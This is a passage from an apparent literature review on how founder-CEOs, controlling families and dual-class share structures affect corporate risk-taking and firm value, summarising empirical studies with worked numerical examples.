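If share returns are normally distributed around zero, raising their standard deviation from 20 points to 30 makes a loss of more than 40% four times as likely, and the ratio is higher for larger losses. The 22% difference that Adams and her co-authors found would raise the standard deviation from 20 points to 24.4 and the chance of losing more than 40% from 2.3% to 5.1%. These figures are only illustrative, because real share returns include more extreme values than a normal distribution does.

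An investor with hundreds of holdings has little reason to mind if one company takes large risks. A lender has more reason to mind, because it loses money if the company fails but earns no extra interest if the company triples in value. People outside the company could be in a similar position if its failed gambles harm them and its successes don't benefit them. Share returns don't measure that harm.

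### Overconfidence

A founder may also take a gamble because they misjudge the odds. The project described earlier either raises a company's value by 60% or cuts it by 50%. An owner with logarithmic utility and 90% of their wealth in the company refuses it at equal odds, but accepts it if they believe the chance of success is above about 58%. Modest overconfidence is therefore enough to cancel the caution that comes from concentrated wealth.

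Overconfidence is worse for shareholders than a taste for risk. If the true chance of success is 40%, the project loses 6% on average, so someone who simply doesn't mind risk turns it down, but a founder who thinks the chance is 60% goes ahead. Overconfidence can therefore lower a company's average return as well as widen the spread of its returns.

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, looked for signs of overconfidence at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small American companies. Founders used more optimistic language than hired chief executives on Twitter and in earnings calls with investors, and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out to be too high. According to *Disposable confidence*, a short Outlook Business article on the research, founders were also more likely to hold on to an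 unreasonably large number of stock options. An executive with most of their wealth in the company would normally exercise valuable options early and sell the shares, so holding on suggests that they expect the price to keep rising.

Each of these signs has another possible explanation. Optimistic language may be salesmanship, and a founder may keep options because they like risk or don't want to give up a stake in their company. The forecasts are the most persuasive evidence because researchers can compare them with what the company later earned. A founder with better information than outsiders should make more accurate forecasts, so better information would not explain forecasts that are too high.

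In *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* (2016), Tang, Li and Liu used a large survey of chief executives in China and found that founders took more risk than hired managers. They attribute the difference to overconfidence. The difference was smaller among younger chief executives, in simpler and more predictable business conditions, and when the chief executive chaired the board. The last finding fits poorly with the idea that founders take more risk because nobody can stop them.

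### People who choose risk

Starting a company is risky, so the people who do it are probably not a random sample. Fahlenbrach cites earlier research that found entrepreneurs perceived and managed risk very differently from bankers and coped better with ambiguity. If founders tolerate more risk than hired managers, their companies could be riskier even when the founders judge the odds correctly and have to persuade a sceptical board.

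Researchers can show that a chief executive's personal taste for risk affects the company only if they measure that taste outside the business. In *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, Cain and McKeon (2016) searched American aviation records for the names of about 3,100 chief executives and found that 179 held pilot certificates. Flying a small private plane is over 30 times as dangerous per hour as driving a car. Most of these pilots lived near large commercial airports, and about half lacked the rating needed to fly in poor visibility, so they were probably flying for pleasure.

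Annual share volatility was 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher at companies run by pilots, depending on what else Cain and McKeon adjusted for. Average volatility was 38.8%, so the increase was roughly 6 to 9%. The largest estimate came from comparing each company with itself under different chief executives, which makes it less likely that pilots were joining companies that were already volatile. Pilots' companies also borrowed more, by about 11% of the typical company's debt, and were more likely to buy other companies. Acquisitions in the sample were usually associated with lower volatility, but pilots' acquisitions tended to raise it. Cain and McKeon found no sign that these acquisitions destroyed value on average.

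This is good evidence that a chief executive's taste for risk can affect the whole company, but Cain and McKeon didn't study founders specifically. Founders borrow less, though we might expect them to borrow more, as the pilots did, if they were simply people who like risk.

### Risky businesses with little debt

Nishikawa's *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (2020) separates business risk from financing risk. Her sample covers S&P 1500 companies from 2001 to 2014, excluding banks and utilities, and founders were chief executives in about 10% of the 11,428 company-years. After adjusting for company and chief executive characteristics, she found that total share volatility was 6.3% higher under founders. Research spending was 25% higher. Debt was about 12% lower, and founder-led companies had more cash and other short-term assets relative to their short-term bills.

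Nishikawa also reports that operating leverage, the percentage change in operating profit when sales change by 1%, was 45% higher under founders. This estimate is less convincing because the measure is probably very noisy. A profitable company with any fixed costs should score above 1, but the sample average is only 0.24.

A founder who wants to keep the company has reason to combine a riskier business with less debt, because a failed research project loses money but a missed debt payment can lead to the founder losing control. Nishikawa also found that founder-led companies faced less risk of lawsuits. Like the family firms that reduced their exposure to exchange rates, these founders are cautious about risks they can reduce without giving up the projects they believe in.

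The 6.3% difference in volatility is much smaller than the 22% that Adams and her co-authors found among the largest companies in the 1990s. In the earlier example, a 6.3% increase in volatility would raise the chance of losing more than 40% from 2.3% to 3.0%, while a 22% increase would raise it to 5.1%. Nishikawa studied smaller companies in a later period and adjusted for more factors, including the company's cash and the chief executive's pay incentives, so it is hard to say exactly why the two estimates differ. She also found that the difference in overall volatility was larger when the founder chaired the board, but didn't depend on whether the founder had a large stake. The result for chairing the board supports the power explanation and is the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found in China.

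### Investment, acquisitions and share returns

Fahlenbrach's data include 123 handovers from a founder to a non-founder, so he could compare each company before and after the change. Research spending was about 22% higher under the founder, relative to the average company's spending, and spending on buildings and equipment was 38% higher. The 38% estimate is imprecise and only marginally significant.

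Fahlenbrach's estimates imply that founders also made about 46% more acquisitions a year within their own industry than other chief executives did, and practically no more outside it. Their total spending on acquisitions was similar relative to the value of their companies, so their deals were smaller on average. A cautious owner would instead buy businesses in unrelated industries, because that would smooth profits more. But a series of small purchases in a familiar industry is less dangerous than one enormous purchase.

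High investment can mean that founders spot good opportunities or that nobody can stop them from wasting money. Investors didn't react badly when founders announced acquisitions, so share prices gave little sign of waste. From 1993 to 2002, an investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company in the sample, and updated the list each July, would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard model of share returns predicts. After Fahlenbrach adjusted for many other characteristics of the companies and their chief executives, the extra return was 4.4% a year.

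The extra return is puzzling because anyone can find out whether a founder runs a company, so share prices should already reflect any advantage. Fahlenbrach considered whether founders had pursued aggressive growth that happened to pay off in the 1990s boom and might do badly in other periods. But when he adjusted for how much the companies invested, the extra return hardly changed.

More recent data support only some of his findings. *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value*, a 2026 master's thesis by Pettersson and Zymeri, studied 1,578 American companies from 2010 to 2024. Founder-led companies still had higher market values relative to their assets and spent more on research, but their spending on buildings and equipment did not consistently differ from that of other companies. They no longer had higher share returns; the difference was slightly negative after adjusting for industry, year and company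 characteristics, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in comparisons of each company with itself over time.

Their sample leaves out companies that entered the database after 2010, so it misses many young founder-led technology companies. It also has almost exactly 15 years of data per company, so it contains hardly any companies that failed or were sold along the way. This makes it poorly suited to studying founders whose gambles ended badly, though leaving out those companies should, if anything, make founders' returns look better. The thesis gives good reason to doubt that investors can still expect an extra return from founder-led companies.

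### When a founder dies or falls ill

Founders' deaths and serious illnesses are better evidence than planned departures, whose timing may depend on the company's prospects. The right-hand column below gives Fitzgerald's results for companies that lost a founder to death or serious illness, compared with similar companies that kept theirs. The middle column gives the results of Fahlenbrach and Nishikawa.

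| | Founder-led companies compared with others | Companies after losing a founder |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 22–25% higher | No clear difference |
| Acquisitions | More, but smaller | 50% more likely |
| Debt | About 12% lower | 12% higher |
| Company value | Higher | No clear difference |

Only the result for debt holds up fully. Founders appear to keep debt low through their own decisions, since debt rises when someone else takes over.

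The result for research spending suggests that much of the difference in ordinary comparisons comes from the kind of company that still has a founder in charge, or from the timing of planned departures. Losing a founder did reduce the innovation companies produced from their research by about 10%. Hired successors made up for this partly by buying companies with useful technology, and investors reacted better to their acquisitions than to founders'. The finding that acquisitions became more likely conflicts with Fahlenbrach's results. Fitzgerald's comparison is more credible on this point because Fahlenbrach's instruments, a company's name and its date of incorporation, could be related to acquisitions in ways he didn't account for.

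Karim (2021), in *Essays in Empirical Corporate Finance*, studied share prices around the sudden deaths of 165 chief executives between 1964 and 2018, treating heirs as a separate group from founders and hired managers. From the day before the death to two days after it, shares rose by 1.56% on average when a founder died and fell by 2.89% when a hired manager died. Investors apparently thought the companies would be better off without their founders.

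Karim's explanation is that founders took more private benefits. His index of these benefits combined signs of empire building, avoiding effort, moving company money to insiders, breaking duties to shareholders and giving jobs to relatives. Founders scored about twice as high as hired managers, and once Karim adjusted for the index, investors' reactions to the two groups' deaths no longer differed. Among all the chief executives, investors also reacted more strongly to signs that the person had invested too little than to signs that they had invested too much. This doesn't fit the view that investors welcomed the deaths because the chief executives had taken reckless risks.

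A price change over four days shows what investors expected, which may differ from what happened later. Sudden death is also more common at 70 than at 40, so the founders in such studies may have been less effective than they once were. These limits may explain why Karim found a gain where Fitzgerald found no overall effect on value. But neither result supports the view, suggested by simple comparisons of market value, that keeping a founder in charge makes a company more valuable.

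The deaths provide less evidence about risk, because the main results of both studies concern value and company policy. The finding that founders make returns more volatile therefore still rests on ordinary comparisons between companies, which may partly reflect the kinds of company that founders run. A test using deaths would need to account for debt, which makes a company's shares more volatile. If a successor borrows more, share volatility could stay the same even as the business itself becomes safer.

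## Families and the wish to keep control

A founder who borrows little is less likely to lose the company to lenders. Families may go further, giving up money or endangering the business to stay in charge. Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, argue that besides profit, a firm gives its family an identity, influence and something to pass on to the next generation. They call the value of these non-financial benefits socioemotional wealth, and they expect families to take financial risks to avoid losing it.

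Gomez-Mejia and colleagues separate two kinds of risk. Performance hazard is the chance that a company fails or falls short of its targets. Venturing risk is the extra variation in results that comes from trying new products, technologies or methods. They predict that a family will accept more performance hazard if it must do so to keep control, but will take less venturing risk because the company is already vulnerable. A family that simply disliked financial risk would avoid both.

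### Putting a price on control

The logarithmic test used earlier for gambles shows how one family can be both bold and cautious. Suppose a family can hand its company to a larger group and be certain of keeping its current wealth. If it stays independent, it has an equal chance of ending up with 1.1 or 0.7 times that wealth. The product of these multiples is 0.77, which is less than 1, so a family that cares only about money hands the company over.

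Now suppose the family values control as much as having 15% more wealth. If the company survives in both outcomes of independence, each is worth 1.15 times as much to the family, and the product rises to 1.02. The family stays independent, even though independence is riskier and costs it 10% of its wealth on average.

The same family may refuse a good venture. Suppose a new product would leave it with either 1.3 or 0.9 times its current wealth, but needs so much outside capital that the family would lose control. Multiplying the two outcomes gives 1.17, which is above 1, so the venture is attractive on money alone. Dividing each outcome by 1.15 to account for the loss of control lowers the result to 0.88, which is below 1, so the family refuses.

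The threat of failure complicates the prediction. If the bad outcome of independence is that the company closes, the family loses control in that case too. Control then adds value only to the good outcome, and the family stays independent only if control is worth at least 30% of its wealth. A family whose company is close to bankruptcy may therefore give up some control to save it.

### Olive oil mills in Jaén

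Gomez-Mejia and colleagues tested the theory with annual government records of every olive oil mill in the Spanish province of Jaén from 1944 to 1998. Families owned 1,237 of the mills at some point. The nonfamily group included 229 mills owned by unrelated investors and run by professional managers.

An independent mill could join a cooperative at any time without paying an entry fee, and the cooperative could hardly ever refuse it. The cooperative guaranteed a price per ton of olives, paid little tax, and offered its members technical help and better access to loans. But the decision was irreversible. The mill had to drop the family's name, and almost every mill that joined sold its plant and equipment to the cooperative. The family went from running its own business to having one vote among about 100 members.

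The paper doesn't give the percentage of each group that eventually joined, but its yearly indicator of joining averages 0.001 for family mills and 0.10 for the others. If these averages are annual rates, 0.1% of family mills and 10% of the others joined each year. At those rates, about 1% of family mills and 65% of the others would join within ten years. The paper's main regression, which adjusts for size, age, technology, local custom and other factors, implies a similar gap. The table converts the regression's coefficients into a mill's chance of joining in a given year.

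| Type of mill | Chance of joining, relative to a nonfamily mill |
|---|---|
| Founding family owns and runs it | 1/129 |
| Later relatives own and run it | 1/40 |
| Later relatives own it, hired managers run it | 1/24 |
| All family mills | 1/87 |

By the paper's estimates, mills that stayed under family control were nearly twice as likely to fail as those that gave it up, and they sold roughly 16% less relative to similar mills. But their sales were steadier. The standard deviation of tons sold averaged 5% of the mean at family mills and 13% at the others, although adjusting for other factors reduced the gap to about 2 points.

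The financial benefits of joining were common knowledge in these small towns, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the families' choice. But they may have been partly protecting their income. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues suggest that many founders went into business because they had no other good way to earn a living, and relatives who worked at a mill could have lost their jobs when the cooperative took over.

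The size of the gap also raises a question about how the researchers coded ownership. They counted a mill as family-owned while it stayed in family hands and as nonfamily once it joined a cooperative. They recorded ownership at the start of each year, which should keep a mill in the family group for the year in which it joined. If they coded any family mills after the mills had joined, they would have counted them as nonfamily mills that joined, which would exaggerate the gap.

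The evidence on venturing is weaker. An olive mill has few chances to try anything new, so its sales could be steady even if its owners were willing to start new ventures.

### Diversification and new ventures

Anderson and Reeb found that family firms were less diversified than other companies. The wish to keep control may explain this, since moving into other industries or countries can mean relying on outside managers. In *Diversification Decisions in Family-Controlled Firms*, Gomez-Mejia, Makri and Larraza Kintana (2010) compared 160 family-controlled companies with 200 others. The family companies again diversified less, both at home and abroad, and those that did expand abroad preferred regions with a similar culture. These results fit a wish to keep control better than ordinary risk aversion, which should lead families to diversify more.

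Families were more willing to diversify when business risk was higher. Socioemotional wealth could explain this, because a family that loses the company also loses the non-financial benefits of owning it. But ordinary risk aversion predicts the same thing, so the finding doesn't support one explanation over the other.

Other studies contradict the prediction that families avoid new ventures. Zahra (2005), in *Entrepreneurial Risk Taking in Family Firms*, surveyed American manufacturers, 209 of which classified themselves as family firms. Among these, firms with greater family ownership and involvement took more entrepreneurial risk, while those whose founders had long been CEO took less. *Risk Taking Behavior in Chilean Listed Family Firms*, which covers 133 companies from 2009 to 2016, reports that profits were more volatile at family firms than at others.

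### Stock options that change little

If controlling owners closely monitor risk, a chief executive's pay should have less influence on how much risk the company takes. *CEO Incentives, Socioemotional Wealth and Risk Taking Among Founder and Family Firms* tests this on 504 listed American manufacturers between 2004 and 2011. A founder or family controlled 88 of them.

Besides encouraging risk, stock options can encourage caution, because options that are already valuable give the executive something to lose. The study measures the incentive to take risks by assuming that the share price grows by 5.3% a year until the options expire:

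$$\text{prospective gain} = N \times (1.053^{t} - 1) \times P$$

Here *N* is the number of options, *t* is the number of years until they expire and *P* is the share price. With 100,000 options, six years and a price of $40, the prospective gain is about $1.45 million.

At companies without a controlling founder or family, executives with larger prospective gains took more risk, and those with more to lose took less. Both responses were much weaker at founder and family firms, where the response to prospective gains almost disappeared. The difference between the two groups of companies was greater among those closer to bankruptcy. The published version, *CEO Risk Taking and Socioemotional Wealth* (2019), concludes that families curb both excessive caution and excessive risk-taking by chief executives.

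Part of this has a simpler explanation. About half of the chief executives at the founder and family firms were founders or their relatives, and options matter less to someone whose family already owns a large part of the company. The measure of risk-taking is also hard to interpret because it combines research spending, investment in buildings and equipment, and long-term debt. Founder CEOs tend to spend more on research and borrow less, and these differences can offset each other in a single score.

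### Founders, heirs and lone founders

The options study groups founders with families because founders, like families, are attached to their companies and often want a relative to succeed them. It cites an estimate that 77% of founder firms later become family-controlled and family-managed. But founders and heirs have very different business records.

Villalonga and Amit compared the market values of Fortune 500 companies with their total assets. Family ownership was associated with a higher value only when the founder was chief executive or chaired the board alongside a hired one. Companies with a descendant as chief executive were worth less than nonfamily companies, even if the founder still chaired the board. They conclude that small shareholders lose more from an heir's control than from the usual conflict with hired managers, but less from a founder's control.

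The second generation accounted for the whole loss. Third-generation companies contributed positively to value, so the results don't show families getting steadily worse at running companies. Survival may explain some of this pattern, because a family that manages its company badly in the second generation may have no company left to pass on to the third.

Even among founders' companies, performance seems to depend on whether relatives are involved. *Are family firms really superior performers?* (Miller, Le Breton-Miller and colleagues, 2007) separated lone-founder firms from those where relatives were also present, and found that lone-founder firms outperformed other companies. *Looking Back at and Forward From Family Governance and Firm Performance* (Miller and Le Breton-Miller, 2018) describes the results for family firms as mixed and dependent on the details of ownership and management.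 *Lone-Founder Firms in China* repeats the comparison in a country with many state-owned companies and again finds that lone-founder firms did best.

These comparisons don't show that relatives cause the difference. Lone-founder firms are often younger, and relatives may not have had time to join them. A company still growing fast under its founder would look better than an older one whatever the relatives did. The deaths and illnesses discussed earlier also provide little evidence that keeping a founder in charge raises a company's value.

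### When a relative takes over

*Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) examined 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies with concentrated ownership or an involved founding family. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related to the departing one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. These companies later had lower operating profits, and lower market values relative to their book values, than those that appointed an unrelated person.

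The decline was most noticeable where the heir had not attended a selective college. If families appointed relatives mainly when a company's prospects were poor and no good outsider wanted the job, we would not expect the heir's college to make much difference. The result suggests that some families chose weak candidates because they were relatives.

In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) addressed the problem of prospects more directly. In Danish data, they used the sex of the departing chief executive's firstborn child as an instrument for family succession. A family member is more likely to take over if the first child is a boy, but the child's sex is random and has no obvious connection with the company's prospects decades later.

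To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose 40% of chief executives with a firstborn son hand over to a relative, compared with 30% of those with a firstborn daughter, and profitability falls by 0.5 percentage points more in the first group. If the child's sex affects profitability only through the choice of successor, the 10-point difference in the rate of family succession must account for the whole 0.5-point difference in profitability. Each extra family succession therefore lowers profitability by an average of 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 percentage points.

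Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that family successions reduced operating profit as a share of assets by at least four percentage points. The loss was larger than a simple comparison suggests, perhaps because families are more willing to hand a healthy company to a relative. It was especially large in fast-growing industries, industries with highly skilled workers, and relatively large companies.

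However, the estimate applies only to families whose choice of successor depended on the sex of the first child. An heir who gets the job for that reason may be less suitable than one the family would have chosen anyway, so the average loss from family succession may be less than four points.

Lemos and Scur reach a similar conclusion in a later paper, *The Ties That Bind*. They judge the evidence on family ownership to be mixed, but conclude that appointing a family member as chief executive generally harms productivity. A family that wants to keep control might knowingly accept lower productivity, as the theory of socioemotional wealth predicts. Parents may also overrate their children. The succession studies measure average performance, however, and lower profits don't show whether heirs take more risk than outsiders.

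### Inferring motives from ownership

In most of these studies, researchers don't ask family members what they value. They record who owns a company and what it does, then attribute the difference between family firms and others to socioemotional wealth. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues list this among the limitations of the olive mill study. The difference could also come from habit, a shortage of other jobs or a mistaken belief that the family can manage the risk.

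Researchers can also use the theory to explain opposite results after the fact. The olive mill study attributes steadier sales to socioemotional wealth, while the Chilean study attributes more volatile profits to families pursuing opportunities that protect their financial and socioemotional wealth in the long run. The options study cites the olive mills as an example of families giving up control when in distress, but Gomez-Mejia and colleagues reported that, compared with other owners, families became more reluctant to join a cooperative as their prospects worsened.

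Defenders reply that ownership is a good proxy. The options study cites data on Swedish companies in which measures of family ownership correlated at around 0.95 with other signs of family influence, such as the number of relatives employed and their presence on the board and in top management. This is good evidence that ownership measures a family's influence, but it doesn't show why the family uses that influence as it does. A family with many relatives on the payroll has financial as well as emotional reasons to keep control.

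A better defence is that families were most reluctant to join a cooperative where the founding family still ran the mill, as the theory had predicted. But those families probably also depended most on the mill for work. A more convincing test would measure how much family members value control before they face such a choice, then check whether those who value it most give up the most money to keep it.

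## Votes that exceed ownership: dual-class shares

A family that needs outside capital may have to choose between expanding the company and keeping control of it. Dual-class shares remove much of that conflict, because the company can sell low-vote shares while the family or founder keeps most of the votes. But with each sale, the person in charge bears a smaller part of any loss their decisions cause.

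### What a private benefit costs the controller

Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of the cash-flow rights and has to choose between two projects. The worse project would leave the company worth *L* less than the better one, but would give the controller extra private benefits worth *b*. The controller bears only *aL* of the loss and keeps all of *b*, so they prefer the worse project when *aL* is less than *b*, or

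$$L < \frac{b}{a}$$

Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis made this argument in 2000. For a private benefit of $5 million, an owner with 50% of the cash-flow rights will tolerate a loss to the company of up to $10 million. An owner with 10% will tolerate up to $50 million, and one with 2.5% up to $200 million. The limit doubles whenever the stake halves, so selling the same number of shares raises it more when the owner has fewer left. Going from 50% to 45% raises the limit by about $1 million, while going from 10% to 5% raises it by $50 million.

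The inequality doesn't include votes, but the controller needs them to choose the worse project. In a company with one vote per share, the other shareholders could dismiss a 10% owner who chose it. Investors who foresee the problem will pay less for the shares when the company lists, and the founder bears that loss. The founder will still be tempted when choosing a project later, because the shares have already been sold at the lower price.

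A controller who owns little of the company may prefer a safer project even when a riskier one would add more value. Suppose a venture would add $30 million to the company's value on average, but has a one-in-ten chance of failing so badly that lenders take over and the controller loses their post. If the post is worth $50 million to them, the risk of losing it costs them $5 million on average. A controller who owns 50% of the company would still go ahead, because their share of the added value is $15 million, but one who owns 10% would turn the venture down, because their share is only $3 million.

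The same inequality can favour risk. Suppose the controller wants to build rockets, which would lose the company $30 million on average but give the controller satisfaction worth $5 million. The 50% owner would bear $15 million of the loss and so drops the idea, while the 10% owner would bear only $3 million and builds the rockets. Whether a small stake leads to more or less risk-taking therefore depends on what the controller wants from control. Someone who values the salary and status will protect the post, but someone who took it to pursue a particular aim may risk the company for that aim.

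A smaller stake can also lead a controller to take more risk, even if they get no private benefits from control, because less of their wealth is tied up in the company.

### Visions that outsiders can't yet judge

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that entrepreneurs want control mainly to carry out a strategy they sincerely believe will beat the market, not to gain private benefits. If the strategy works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings. But strategies take years, and investors who see poor results partway through can't tell whether the cause is incompetence, a temporary setback or bad luck. Even when investors and the entrepreneur have the same information, they may disagree about the odds of success. Control protects the entrepreneur from losing the company in the meantime.

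Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as an example. Investors controlled Ford's first car company and wanted to start selling at once, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually shut the company down. Investors in his second company replaced him after the same argument. Ford kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became a great success. However, the investors who removed him from the second company renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story shows how much founders value control but doesn't prove that founders are right.

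A founder with a vision believes that *L* in the inequality is negative, meaning that the project investors dislike is the better one. They would choose it even if they owned the whole company. An outsider can't easily distinguish this founder from one pursuing a personal aim, since both go ahead against investors' wishes. A sincere but overconfident founder also does damage, however large their stake.

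Protecting founders can still benefit shareholders if the successes are large enough. Suppose continuing a doubtful project earns $300 million when the founder is right and loses $100 million when the founder is wrong. Shareholders then gain on average as long as founders are right more than a quarter of the time. At a success rate of 30%, the average gain is $20 million, but seven projects in ten lose money. Control that founders use to pursue a vision can therefore benefit shareholders on average while making results much more variable.

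### Which companies list with unequal votes

Adams and Ferreira report that dual-class companies rose from about 10% of new American listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the increase starting around 2010. Their sample of 3,290 listings excludes investment funds, blank-cheque companies and very cheap shares. The finance professor Jay Ritter puts the 2025 proportion somewhat higher, at 41% of all listings, and at 15 of the 31 technology listings, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

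Dual-class companies are also larger than others when they list. In the 2000s, they made up about a tenth of new listings by number but closer to a third by market value. Until 2014, technology companies were no more likely than others to choose unequal votes. In 2020–2022 and in 2025, dual-class companies accounted for about 95% of the market value of newly listed technology companies.

According to Adams and Ferreira's review, an American company first authorised non-voting common shares in 1898, and by 1926 the New York Stock Exchange refused to list them after a public outcry. Dual-class shares returned during the takeover wave of the 1980s, when many listed companies adopted them. Since 1994, the exchanges have let companies list with unequal votes but have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. Founders who want the structure therefore have to put it in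 place before listing.

Researchers disagree about why more founders now get control through dual-class shares. Aggarwal, Eldar and co-authors (2022) point to bargaining power, because founders who can raise plenty of private money don't need to list on investors' terms. Field and Lowry (2022) think founders mainly want to escape investor discipline, and found that mutual funds were less likely to support the directors of newly listed dual-class companies. Adams and Ferreira, who review both papers, reply that founders could have used their bargaining power to get a higher price for their shares. Founders might choose control instead because they want private benefits, but the vision theory explains that choice equally well.

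Many dual-class companies don't have a founder with a majority of the votes. Among the dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017 that Field and Lowry studied, about a third were founder firms, and in nearly 60% the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. A parent company held the high-vote shares in about 22%. Averages across dual-class companies therefore combine several kinds of controller with different aims.

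### Votes, ownership and company value

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, built the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders (directors and executives) held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Dual-class shares let the researchers estimate the effects of votes and ownership on company value separately, which is hard to do when each share has one vote. They measured value by Tobin's *q*, a company's market value relative to the value of its assets.

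In simple regressions, Gompers and colleagues found that company value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their votes. They then used instrumental variables because weaker companies may choose unequal votes. The estimates were similar in size but less precise, and the effect of votes largely lost statistical significance. One instrument was whether a company bore a person's name. This is a doubtful choice because such companies often have a founder or family in charge, which could affect value directly.

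The inequality predicts that, among controllers who can't be outvoted, those with smaller stakes do more harm. In about 40% of the dual-class companies, insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the cash-flow rights, so these companies provide a fairly direct test. Value rose with insiders' ownership in this group too, and the result was significant in three of the five regressions that used instruments. This is some support for the theory, although the instruments were weak as well as doubtful.

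*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examines how such companies might lose value. It covers 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003, in which insiders held an average of 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the cash-flow rights. Where insiders' votes exceeded their ownership by more, chief executives earned more and large increases in capital spending added less to shareholder value. Share prices also reacted worse to these companies' acquisitions, and their managers were less likely to abandon deals that investors disliked.

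Their fourth result concerns cash, which managers can easily misuse. An extra dollar of cash was worth about 4 cents less to outside shareholders when insiders' share of the votes was 2.3 times their share of the profits than when it was 1.3 times. The middle half of companies had ratios between these two figures, so the difference between typical companies is small, and it is of borderline statistical significance. The effect was stronger where insiders had more than half of the votes.

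Adams and Ferreira point out that the ratio rises both when insiders have more votes and when they own less, so the results of Masulis and colleagues may come from low ownership alone. That would still fit the inequality, in which the ownership stake determines how strong the temptation is. But it would mean that reducing a controller's votes does little good unless the controller loses the majority.

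### Advantages that fade with age

A founder's special knowledge may matter most when the company is young, while private benefits may grow as the founder becomes more established. Kim and Michaely (2018), in *Sticking Around Too Long?*, tested this idea on about 900 American dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. During their first 12 years as listed companies, dual-class companies traded at a 9% premium to comparable companies with equal votes. As they matured, their value fell 10% more than that of the others. Twelve years was the median age in the sample, not an estimate of when the advantage ends, and other cutoffs between 5 and 15 years gave similar results.

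A later version of the research, Kim, Levit and Michaely's *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026), adds a model of the founder's incentives. Founders put in effort early on, and shareholders in a company with equal votes can then dismiss them once the work is done. Founders who foresee this will make less effort. Unequal votes remove the threat, but they also let the founder divert part of the company's cash flow. After *t* years, the fraction diverted is

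$$b_t = \varphi\,(1 - e^{-\tau t})$$

where *φ* is the most the founder will ever take and *τ* is how quickly the founder becomes entrenched.

Suppose that secure control leads a founder to build a company that generates 25% more cash. Let *φ* be 30% and *τ* be 0.05, so that the founder diverts none of the cash at first and 12% of it after ten years. If investors discount future dividends at a rate 10 percentage points above the company's growth rate, the company's shares start out worth 12.5% more than they would with equal votes. The premium disappears after about 14 years and eventually becomes a 12.5% discount, because shareholders then lose more to diversion than they still gain from the founder's early work.

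To test the model, Kim and colleagues followed companies that changed their voting structure between 1971 and 2022. About 230 switched to unequal votes and about 350 switched to equal votes. In the year a company adopted unequal votes, its Tobin's *q* rose by 0.21 relative to companies that didn't, but the gap had essentially disappeared ten years later. When companies listed for 12 years or less announced a switch to unequal votes, their shares rose by 2.9%. The reaction at companies listed for longer was 3.5 percentage points lower.

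Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 newly listed dual-class companies with similar companies that had equal votes. At first, the dual-class companies were worth more only if the founder was a manager and younger than 49. They later became worth less than their matches, mainly where the gap between insiders' votes and ownership had widened. Insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% over eight years. By the inequality, that fall would raise the company loss a controller tolerates for a $5 million personal benefit from about $11 million to about $15 million.

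| Study | Comparison | Early premium | When it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Michaely | Dual-class companies and others, by years since listing | 9% | After about 12 years |
| Kim and colleagues | Companies that adopted unequal votes and those that didn't | 0.21 in Tobin's *q* | About 10 years after the switch |
| Cremers and co-authors | Matched new listings | 14% | From the seventh year after listing |

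The premium seems to last for roughly 7 to 12 years, but none of the three studies assigned unequal votes at random. The comparison of switching companies is the most convincing, because their value had moved similarly to that of the other companies before the switch. Even so, insiders may adopt unequal votes when they expect good years ahead. Many of the switches also date from the takeover wave of the 1980s, and companies that were already listed then may be a poor guide to technology companies whose founders set the votes before listing.

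Adams and Ferreira regard the evidence on value as inconclusive, as they did in their 2008 survey. One reason is that results vary by sample. A study of listings in the 1990s found that dual-class companies sold at a discount from the start, whereas Cremers and co-authors found an early premium. Dual-class companies in the 1990s were mostly family and media businesses, while recent ones are mainly founder-led technology companies. Who the controller is may also matter more than the share structure. In one large American sample, a founder or founding family held the high-vote shares in 89% of dual-class companies, so comparing dual-class companies with all others partly measures the effect of founders and families.

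### Sunset clauses

If the benefits of unequal votes fade, the obvious remedy is to let the structure expire. A sunset clause in a company's charter converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event. Kim and Michaely found such clauses in 66.2% of dual-class companies. Most take effect only when insiders transfer their high-vote shares or let their combined ownership fall below a threshold, so the controller can avoid triggering them. Only 6.4% of the companies had a clause with a fixed time limit, such as the seven years that the review site Yelp adopted in 2012.

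Controllers rarely give up extra votes voluntarily. Of 373 dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015, only 56 had switched to equal votes by the time of the study. Kim and Michaely recommended time limits on dual-class structures, or a regular vote in which low-vote shareholders decide whether to keep them.

In a later paper with Levit, they are less enthusiastic about sunset clauses. A founder who expects to lose control in year seven has less private benefit to gain from early effort, and so may work less hard from the start. Kim and colleagues found that moving to equal votes initially lowered value at companies without a sunset clause, but had no clear effect at companies with one. They suggest that founders with sunset clauses had already been making less effort, so their companies had less value to lose when votes became equal.

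A simpler possible explanation is that investors in a company with a sunset clause expected the change, so the share price already reflected it. The result is therefore weak evidence that sunset clauses discourage founders, though that effect is plausible and supporters of time limits should consider it.

### How long chief executives stay

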